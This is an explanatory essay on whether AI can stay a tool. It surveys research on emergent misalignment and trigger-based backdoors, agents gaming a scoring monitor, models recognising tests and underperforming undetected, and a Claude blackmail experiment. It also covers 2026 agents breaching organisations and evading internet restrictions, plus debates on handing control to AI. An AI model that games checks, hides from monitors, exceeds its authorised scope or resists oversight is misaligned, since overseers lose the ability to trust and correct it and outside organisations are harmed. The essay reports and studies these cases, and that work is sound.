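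The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never been told about, and they held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a comparison run where the agents had only one test to improve, the gains did not generalise. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers had each spent up to eight hours on their own ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150 attempts.

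This is some of the best evidence for the argument from repair. However, in two runs on sycophancy that the paper reports, the agents closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap, so most of the fault remained. Chen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. Nobody checked whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

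The method also requires an existing test for the fault. It could have helped OpenAI in April 2025 only if the company had already decided to measure sycophancy before launching updates. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults as a problem they have not solved.

The agents sometimes cheated too. A monitoring program flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the paper reports came from these 39 attempts. Still, if people rely on AI to repair AI, they also have to check the AI that makes the repairs.

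### When training on code changes everything else

Jan Betley and colleagues found one fault by accident, which they describe in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each request came with an answer whose code contained a security hole that the answer did not mention. When they then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued that humanity should be eradicated.

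The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on 48 they had fixed in advance, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the later model GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but this time the user said that the code was for a security course. The effect largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone could not have caused it. Something about the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger. It then gave the disturbing answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have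 found nothing wrong.

Researchers trained a model on computer code to set its behaviour in that area, and unexpectedly changed its behaviour in many others. They had no obvious reason to check what it said about dictators, for example. Engineers who replace a valve, by contrast, know roughly which other systems to check.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. They compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. They argue that a model learns many kinds of character from the text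 it reads, and that training on bad answers makes it more likely to answer as a bad character would.

The persona account has gained some support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such patterns to web pages with stories about villains and domination. Training models on those pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training them on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same material did. When Nadaf blocked a small group of persona patterns throughout training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

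Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how much a model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts differed from its average activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training examples tended to produce more evil answers. The average correlation between the rankings by distance and by evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean one ranking exactly reversed the other. They calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less reliable. Rewriting the training content in a different format, such as code instead of advice, cut the effect by about half.

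Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict its answers afterwards. This is encouraging for the tool view, because developers could use such measurements to decide what to recheck after changing a model. However, researchers only knew to try predicting this because of an accidental discovery.

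The size of the effect is also uncertain. Nadaf's own runs on a smaller model did not reproduce the difference between training on insecure code and training on the same code for a course. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect brittle and reports that an apparent, almost immediate cure was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on the questions, the program that judges the answers and the cut-off it uses. They add that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways, and that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread.

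Supporters of the tool view can point out that the researchers chose bad examples on purpose and that the damage was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Correction worked here too, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem. Developers can also train on bad examples by accident, because nobody reads all of the data, and faulty scoring can reward bad answers.

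### Behaving well for the examiner

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, it detected a test from the car's speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

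Language models can often recognise tests too, though nobody programmed them to. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often it mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) since introduced a set of tests that measures how well models distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, and how easily they can recognise each evaluation.

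Newer models show more signs of suspecting that they are being tested. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 wrote significantly more often than earlier Claude models about being tested. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, says the model privately considered whether it might be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. That figure draws on the model's internal activity as well as its writing, so it isn't directly comparable with Apollo's. The newsletter Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol did.

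An AI system may recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it, just as a learner driver may be as careful the day after her driving test as she was during it. In one experiment, however, recognising the test apparently did affect behaviour, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail after Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal signs that the scenario was fictional. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests of Astra can establish.

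In some ways, the problem is worse in AI than it was at Volkswagen. Somebody at the company knew what the software did, and investigators could look for the relevant code and order its removal. Nobody wrote a language model's ability to recognise tests, and that ability may depend on the same general skills that let the model understand any situation. Developers could penalise a model for writing that it might be in a test, but the model might only learn to stop writing it.

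Developers can watch what models do in real use, much like measuring a car's exhaust on the road. OpenAI now runs automatic monitoring whenever Astra uses software tools for customers. This solves the problem of unrealistic tests, but it may catch harm only after it has begun. It also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without detection. Most of this evidence comes from cases where people instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't establish that the model tends to do so without being told.

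Even so, developers can no longer take for granted the fifth condition for repair, that the machine does not work against testing or correction. Being tested in a water tank did not change how a Comet behaved. With today's models, developers have to find out whether a model that behaves well under test also behaves well the rest of the time.

### What went wrong in 2026?

In 2026 AI agents acted outside their authorised scope against real organisations. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By then Hugging Face had made the attack public. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026). According to the Associated Press (2026), OpenAI's agents also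 probed US government websites over the summer.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, but paused training of its latest models again in September. Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

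These pauses partly support the tool view. LeCun said that people don't build a design that turns out to be unsafe, and here a company held back a valuable product after testing it. OpenAI could still stop its systems, but it was slower to notice that it needed to, and pausing training could not undo a break-in that had already happened.

LeCun blames such incidents on badly built test environments, and Anthropic's description of its own tests as misconfigured is consistent with that. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* adds that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. If faulty set-ups fully explain the incidents, companies need better security, and they already know a good deal about how to provide it. However, OpenAI had strengthened its isolation after July, and Press Trust of India (2026) reports that on 20 September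 an agent in training still got around restrictions on its internet access. Anyone who blames the set-up also concedes that isolation, rather than the agents' training, was supposed to keep everyone safe.

Others think the agents were pursuing aims that nobody had wanted them to have. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. Systems whose training rewarded high scores might be expected to take an interest in scoring. Samuel would have said that this aim derived from the programmers' own intentions, and Wiener would have said that such derived aims were what worried him. If this view is right, stronger barriers are useful but won't be enough as agents get better at getting past them. Developers would have to change what training rewards,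 and then find a way to confirm that the models had changed, even though the models can recognise a test.

Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that neither the blackmail in Anthropic's tests nor the Hugging Face break-in is evidence of rogue AI. Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They think the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because such an AI would be an all-powerful general intelligence that can't recognise when carrying out a command has become absurd. A person whose plan keeps failing can ask whether the plan made sense. They argue that language models are instead "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the earlier text has begun but can't question whether the story itself is absurd. They think giving the models tools or a body would not change this.

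This explains how an agent could follow a bad plan to the end without wanting anything. It also fits the persona account of emergent misalignment, in which insecure code leads the model to continue a villain's story. But Archer and Suhendra avoid the contradiction largely by how they define general intelligence. A system that can break into a company but can't question its task is no less dangerous because it falls outside that definition.

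Archer and Suhendra's claim is also hard to test. The signs of "fake" and "fictional" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 look like some recognition that a plot was invented. Archer and Suhendra could reply that a safety test is another familiar story. But no behaviour could prove them wrong if they count every sign of doubt as part of the story.

If they are right, whoever writes the beginning of the story has considerable power over what the model does. Anyone else whose words the model reads, including a stranger who sends an email, has some of that power. People also can't count on the model to notice that a task has stopped making sense, so somebody has to watch for that and be able to step in. Yue was watching and saw at once that the deletions were a mistake, but OpenClaw kept deleting until she reached her computer.

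## Could AI be kept a tool by design?

OpenClaw could delete Summer Yue's email because she had connected it to her mailbox. A program that could only list messages for her to delete might have made the same mistake, but she would not have lost any email. Perhaps developers can keep AI a tool by limiting what it can do beyond giving answers.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that AI could be kept a tool by design. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI with badly chosen goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of his critique, uses Google Maps as an example. It plans routes far better than he does, but it has no "utility", or measure of success, that it acts to maximise. It scores possible routes and displays them, and the driver decides where to go. Karnofsky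 agreed that highly capable agents would be dangerous but thought nobody needed to build them. The *Tool AI* entry on the forum LessWrong credits him with the term.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as following two different procedures. Both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, such as the chance of arriving on time. A tool then describes that action, its likely effects and some good alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. The calculation can be equally sophisticated in both, so a tool doesn't have to be a weak system.

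### Can people judge the advice?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied the same year that Google Maps is much too simple to serve as a model. A driver can see that one of three routes crosses a closed bridge. But even a winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 algorithms, and finding out why it made a particular prediction would be hard.

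A plan to cure a disease would be harder still to check. If it had 20 steps and 10 options at each, there would be 10²⁰ possible plans. No program could display them all, so it would have to pick a few and select which of their consequences to mention. To choose well, it would need a good model of what people care about, which is the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Advice can also change what it describes. If a program predicts that a bank will fail and customers believe it, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

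Yudkowsky therefore thought that building a safe tool would take much of the same expertise as building a safe agent. His reply shows that people can have the final decision without understanding what they are deciding, but having that decision can still be useful. A hospital that receives a puzzling treatment plan can ask other doctors, try it on a few patients or turn it down. If a program starts the treatment itself, the hospital may not have time to do any of these.

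### Why companies build agents

A tool like Google Maps can show you the way to the airport, but you still have to drive, which is why some people take a taxi. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued more generally that agents would outcompete tools because agents save people time and because choosing actions helps a system learn.

Suppose a shop receives 240 refund requests a day, and a program recommends an answer to each. A clerk who spends two minutes checking each recommendation needs eight hours to check them all. A competitor that lets the program pay the refunds itself saves a day's wages. As programs get faster and more accurate, the clerk's wages make up a larger share of the cost of handling refunds, and she catches fewer mistakes.

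Gwern's point about learning holds even for a simple experiment. Suppose a material melts at one of 1,024 whole-number temperatures, and each test shows only whether it has melted at one temperature. A learner that picks its own tests can start in the middle, see which half contains the melting point, and repeat on that half. It finishes after 10 tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A learner that receives tests at random temperatures needs to get both the melting point and the temperature just below it, which takes about 1,500 tests on average. Similarly, a coding agent that can run its program and read the error message has information that a model writing the program in one go does not.

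These arguments are about what is profitable, which laws and customers can change. The cockpit network from Collins Aerospace, for example, only makes suggestions to the pilot. Aviation regulators can insist on such limits because an airline can't fly without their approval, whereas a shop can automate its refunds without anyone's approval.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to keep much of the benefit of agents. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and computing power. One service might translate documents, another might design a bridge, and others might check the bridge for weaknesses. He argued that together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, including develop new services, but no single system would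 have lasting goals covering all of it. A translation service may need to know a great deal about the world, but that knowledge wouldn't give it goals beyond translating.

Drexler was right that a system can have broad knowledge and a small job. But companies built a few general models that translate, design and check, rather than thousands of narrow services, because training one model on everything worked better. A weaker form of his proposal still holds, since each request to a language model is a bounded job and the model does nothing between requests. The software around the model determines whether the job stays bounded.

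### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model only produces text. To make an agent of it, a programmer writes a short program that runs a loop:

1. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of commands it may use.
2. The model writes some text, which may include one of the commands.
3. The program finds the command and carries it out.
4. It adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.
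5. The loop repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the program reaches a limit.

Suppose a woman in Leeds wants to get to Lisbon by Friday for under £300. The model writes a command to search for flights, and the program sends the search to a travel site and adds the prices it receives to the model's input. The model then writes a command to book the cheapest flight. If the site replies that the flight is full, the program adds that message too, and the model tries the next one. It can do this without anyone having written a rule for full flights because its training text and later training tasks contained many examples of people and programs recovering from setbacks.

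The programmer can connect the same model to the travel site in several ways:

| Set-up | What the program can carry out | What the traveller still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing: it shows her the text | Everything, and she books the trip herself |
| Search | Searches for flights and prices | Which flight to take, and she pays for it |
| Booking with approval | Searches, and payments once she has clicked "approve" | Each purchase |
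| Booking alone | Searches, payments and cancellations | The request and perhaps a spending limit |

The weights are identical in all four cases, so an interpretability researcher who examined only the model would find no difference. But the traveller's control changes greatly. When the program only advises, a mistake does no harm until she acts on it. When it books on its own, she sets the goal but can't easily foresee which flight she will get, and stopping it helps only if she notices a mistake before it buys a nonrefundable ticket.

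The approval button also differs from the instruction Yue gave OpenClaw because ordinary code, separate from the model, blocks the payment until the traveller clicks, whatever the model writes. This safeguard works as long as the model has no other way to pay and the traveller reads what she approves.

Small errors matter more in a long loop. If each step is right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the task, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%. Good agents do better because they catch some of their own mistakes, but a person who reads only the final message may never find out about the others.

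The company that trains a model doesn't necessarily decide whether the model becomes an agent. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that answered prompts. Later that month, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it search the web and save files. AutoGPT often got stuck, but only because GPT-4 was not yet good enough. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse to serve such programs, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model in a loop.

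### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to build a system that explains the world without acting on it. He and his colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025). They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world, and they propose to keep the intelligence and remove as much as possible of the other two. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

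The proposed system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system treats text differently from a language model, which learns to continue text as a person would. If a website claims that a pill cures baldness, the Scientist AI should take this as evidence that somebody made the claim, perhaps to sell the pill. It should not aim to please the person asking.

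People could use such a system for research, or as a guardrail that checks the actions of an agent. For each action the agent proposes, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those that fit the data better:

P(harm) = P(theory 1) × P(harm if theory 1 is true) + P(theory 2) × P(harm if theory 2 is true) + …

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder. One theory, with a probability of 99%, is that the folder holds temporary files, which would make the risk of harm 0.1%. The other, with a probability of 1%, is that a hospital stores records there, which would make the risk 50%. The average risk is about 0.6%, so a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 1% would allow the deletion. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) studies a more cautious rule, which uses the risk under the most alarming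 theory that is still plausible. If a probability of 1% counts as plausible, this rule puts the risk at 50% and blocks the deletion.

The 2024 paper proves that such a rule gives an upper limit on the true risk under certain assumptions, including that the correct theory is among those the system considers. The experiments used a toy problem in which an agent chooses between gambles and some outcomes cause an explosion. Building a guardrail for a coding agent is much harder, because nobody can list the possible theories and someone first has to define "harm". A cautious rule would also block many harmless actions, and a company might switch it off if it lost enough working time.

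Someone could also easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent. They could ask it, for example, which command would most probably get a traveller to Lisbon for under £300, have a program carry out the answer, and ask again. The owners of a Scientist AI could refuse to connect it to such a program, but they would have to guard it well, because it would be valuable to anyone who wanted an agent. Using it as a guardrail fits better with commercial pressure, since customers could keep their agents. But the guardrail would have to predict the consequences of an action at least as well as the agent that proposed it.

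### Keep the Future Human

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, starts from the commercial pressure. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent at one task and has little autonomy. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre recommends building systems like these, which have one or two of the properties, but none that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans. He admits that people are so effective because they combine all three. The same combination in AI would let companies replace people entirely, so he is asking them to give up something very profitable.

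Aguirre does not expect companies to do this voluntarily. He wants governments to make developers account for the computing power they use, and to cap that power at, for example, 10²⁷ calculations to train a model and 10²⁰ per second to run one. A computer running at the per-second cap would take about 116 days to reach the training cap. He also wants much stricter legal liability for systems that combine all three properties.

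One objection to Aguirre's three categories is that a ban on autonomy alone would be hard to enforce, because a developer can make a general, intelligent model autonomous by running it in a loop, as AutoGPT showed. His limits on computing power address this objection. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so chips are easier to track than software loops. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits. Rival countries would also have to trust one another's figures. Aguirre's proposal is political, and no experiment can test it in advance.

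### What people do with agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how customers choose between using AI as a tool and using it as an agent. Users of Claude Code can approve its actions one by one or let it approve them all automatically. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

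This is roughly what Gwern predicted, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to supervising the agent generally, which takes less time and may catch more of the mistakes that matter. This kind of supervision works only if someone is watching and the mistakes can be undone.

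Only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for programmers looked irreversible, and a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements and could see only its own side of each exchange, so the figures are rough. Nearly half of the activity was software development, where programmers can undo changes because they keep earlier versions of their work. Agents that make payments or treat patients will not have that advantage.

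Anyone who wants to keep AI a tool therefore has to overcome the preferences of users as well as companies. People can still require approval for the few actions that would do lasting harm. This would take them little time if they could identify those actions beforehand.

### Should people hand over decisions?

In autumn 2026, leading figures at AI companies began to argue about how much people should eventually let AI decide. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, and OpenAI published a version of it as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are Ball's own. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the money and run the factories. If people only slow the company down, he argues, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happens throughout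 the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as the demands of people, or more.

This applies Gwern's argument about refunds to whole companies. Ball finds that people in the industry expect human primacy to end but mostly whisper it or leave it unsaid, so he calls this expectation the "silent consensus". He thinks they should find it outrageous. *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a critical article in The Harvard Salient, says he bases humanity's claim to stay in charge on its having built civilisation, an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". It says he would accept restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. It objects that this would give a government-backed monopoly enormous power, and people who lost their say to such a monopoly might not care much that humans ran it.

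Similarly, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in an early November post that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). One principle in OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* is that human political, social and economic institutions should keep primacy in world affairs.

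On 22 November Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He still believed AI could give everyone more agency, but thought the industry would probably have to leave its "default path".

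Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that these statements were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters point to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they say, it is logical for people to drive far less, or not at all. Likewise, they argue, if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it take charge becomes irrational or even unethical.

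An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Dario Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if this were true, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thinks this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

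Amodei expects AI to save many lives by doing specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, but he would limit what it is allowed to do in some areas. In particular, Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Amodei also accused some other chief executives of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while selling much the same products as everyone else.

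He has a point about the products, since OpenAI and Meta also sell agents that act for their users. But some of his earlier remarks are hard to classify as either governance or tasks. In a 2024 essay quoted by Mills, he suggested, as one possible future, an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. Altman seems to have had this passage in mind, because his post rejected a future in which people perform whatever tasks AI considers worthy of reward.

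Here the car is used to argue for handing over control, though in arguments about AI it usually serves as proof that people stay in control of their machines. For driving, the argument is sound if the safety figures hold up in the places and weather where people want to travel. Nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad, there are enough journeys to measure how often crashes happen, and a city can withdraw a company's permit. The passenger also still chooses the destination. But when voters disagree about taxes or war, they disagree about what the goal should be, which a safety record can't settle. Decisions about war are also too rare to produce such a record.

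Some people who take seriously the idea of handing control to AI worry less about whether to do it than about which AI would receive it. A piece from the research organisation Forethought argues that if people do hand over control, they should choose systems that think carefully about ethics and revise their judgements. Other systems might fix today's moral beliefs for ever, as if people in an earlier century had fixed theirs. The piece treats whether to hand over control as a separate question, so someone who opposes a handover can still agree with it. But if the systems revise their values in ways their makers dislike, the makers will need to be sure that the change reflects better judgement rather than a fault, and by then they may be unable to reverse it.

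Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted on whether companies should build AI that can replace people, so democratic control would start too late. Ball's example of an imaginary company raises a different problem for Amodei's distinction between governance and tasks. The company gives up its tasks one at a time, each for a good reason, and nobody ever decides to hand over the economy. Altman has acknowledged this danger, saying that companies have to guard against accidental as well as intentional transfers of control and take competitive pressure into account, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

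The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that Amodei's reply matches his other public statements, but thinks none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge. The only better alternative to a handover that he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak, who also wants people to keep control, hopes that AI systems that follow instructions can monitor the others and stay ahead of them. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak thinks this will fail at the current pace and doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a limit on that pace.

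## Do other comparisons fit AI better?

Amodei complained in 2026 about chief executives who repeat that AI should be just a tool. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with him, had rejected the word "tool" a year earlier. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech at a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade, but when people turn on the light and look at AI, he said, they see "true creatures".

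Any other comparison has to pass the same test as the comparison with cars. AI must share whatever gives the familiar thing the feature we are interested in, and no critical difference between the two may prevent AI from having that feature.

### A creature or a new species

Clark asked his audience to imagine a hammer factory where a newly made hammer says that it is a hammer. He was thinking of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, which showed many more signs of recognising its own situation than earlier models had. He also recalled the boat that circled a lagoon to score points, and saw no real difference between it and a language model trained to score well on helpfulness.

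A model's remark that it is a model is weak evidence that it is anything like a creature. A talking hammer would be astonishing because hammers can't produce sentences, but language models produce little else. Their training text also includes a great deal about language models, and developers train them to describe themselves as AI. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed signs that it recognised it was being tested. This is better evidence for Clark's view because it concerns the model's behaviour rather than its description of itself.

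Clark says his case does not depend on sentience, which he called "not load-bearing at all" when people asked about it after the speech. Whether the odd behaviour comes from a model acting like a person or from real self-awareness, he sees it as a symptom of something complex that nobody can fully explain or predict. This makes his argument harder to dismiss, but it also means the word "creature" adds little to it. His practical advice would be just as good for an unpredictable machine: AI companies should listen to the public, and people should force them to publish data about jobs, children's safety and misaligned systems.

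The word matters more to Clark's forecast. He said that a system which helps to design its successor will "surely eventually" think about how it might want to be designed, and then, more cautiously, that he can't rule this out. Animals care what happens to them because those that didn't care left fewer descendants. Anyone who expects AI systems to care what happens to them needs another cause. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suggested in 2023 that competition could be one, because companies copy and extend whatever systems succeed, which over time could favour systems that are good at spreading and hard to switch off. Perhaps it could, but people can also select for the traits they want. Companies withdraw models that embarrass them, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and breeders produced tame dogs by selection.

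Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed calling AI a "new digital species" in a TED talk presented in Microsoft AI's *What is AI anyway?* He explained the choice in an October 2024 interview, Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?* He said models will see what their users see, hear what they hear and act on their behalf, and that a species is the closest match for those abilities. He admitted that the comparison also brings in a lot that nobody wants, but thought it framed the question of containment correctly. He was most concerned about models that improve themselves without direct human oversight and models that act online entirely on their own.

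McKay, in *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, called the comparison evocative but probably premature. Its main weakness is that a species feeds and breeds without anyone's permission, while a model runs only on computers that somebody owns and powers. That difference shrinks once copies are outside the owner's control, as Kerr's bees were after 1957. The comparison is therefore useful for thinking about published weights or an agent that copies itself to other people's machines, but much less useful for a model in its developer's data centre. Suleyman has since become warier of lifelike AI, arguing in August 2025 that companies should build AI for people, not AI that seems to be a person.

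Some critics think calling AI a creature is misdirection. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded to Clark's speech by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening people into passing rules that would suit it and hurt smaller firms. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, a survey compiled with help from Claude, traces many early comparisons, such as oracles and wizards, to technology companies, their marketing and early enthusiasts. Clark, in turn, accuses people of spending enormous sums to persuade the public that AI is just a machine. Both accusations could be true. A company that sells AI can profit from either word, since "creature" may make its product seem powerful and "tool" may make it seem safe, so knowing who profits doesn't show which word is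 more accurate.

### Animals and employees

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares robots with domesticated animals in her book *The New Breed* (2021). People have worked with oxen, carrier pigeons and dolphins that find sea mines, all of which can do things people can't and make many of their own decisions. Darling argues that these animals have mostly supplemented human abilities, and that robots could do the same if people stopped designing them as substitutes for humans. She also thinks people have long experience of living with autonomous creatures that sometimes cause harm.

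The comparison captures partial control well, as the example of the guard dog on its leash showed. It also fits one part of training. A respondent in Cheng and colleagues' survey wrote that AI works like teaching a dog tricks, where you reward it for doing well and it improves.

But animals supplement people largely because their skills are so different from ours. Pigeons can't write letters, so they never replaced clerks. Language models, however, learn from human writing and can do many tasks that people do for a living. Darling was writing before ChatGPT, and mainly about robots. Her other reassurance, that people have long experience with animals, depends on animals changing slowly. Someone who buys a retriever knows roughly what to expect because retrievers behaved much the same way fifty years ago, but AI companies replace their models every few months.

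AI can also be compared to an employee. In 2023 Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the University of Pennsylvania, advised people to treat AI as an intern who is fast and eager but sometimes makes things up. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to treat instructions from a business that uses it roughly as it would those of a fairly trusted employer. The comparison is attractive because a manager, like a user of AI, can state a goal in ordinary language, delegate most of the steps and check the result.

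Some methods for managing employees also work on AI agents. A rule that no cashier may both request and approve a payment works whatever the cashier's motives are, so it can limit an agent too. Other methods depend on what employees want. Most people behave well at work partly because they want their wages and a good reputation, fear being fired, and would feel ashamed to cheat a colleague. Nobody has shown that a model has any of these reasons. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since Claude isn't paid, can't quit as a person can, and doesn't consent as a person does. Employees also differ from one another, so a few people in a company of ten thousand may object to a bad order, whereas ten thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake.

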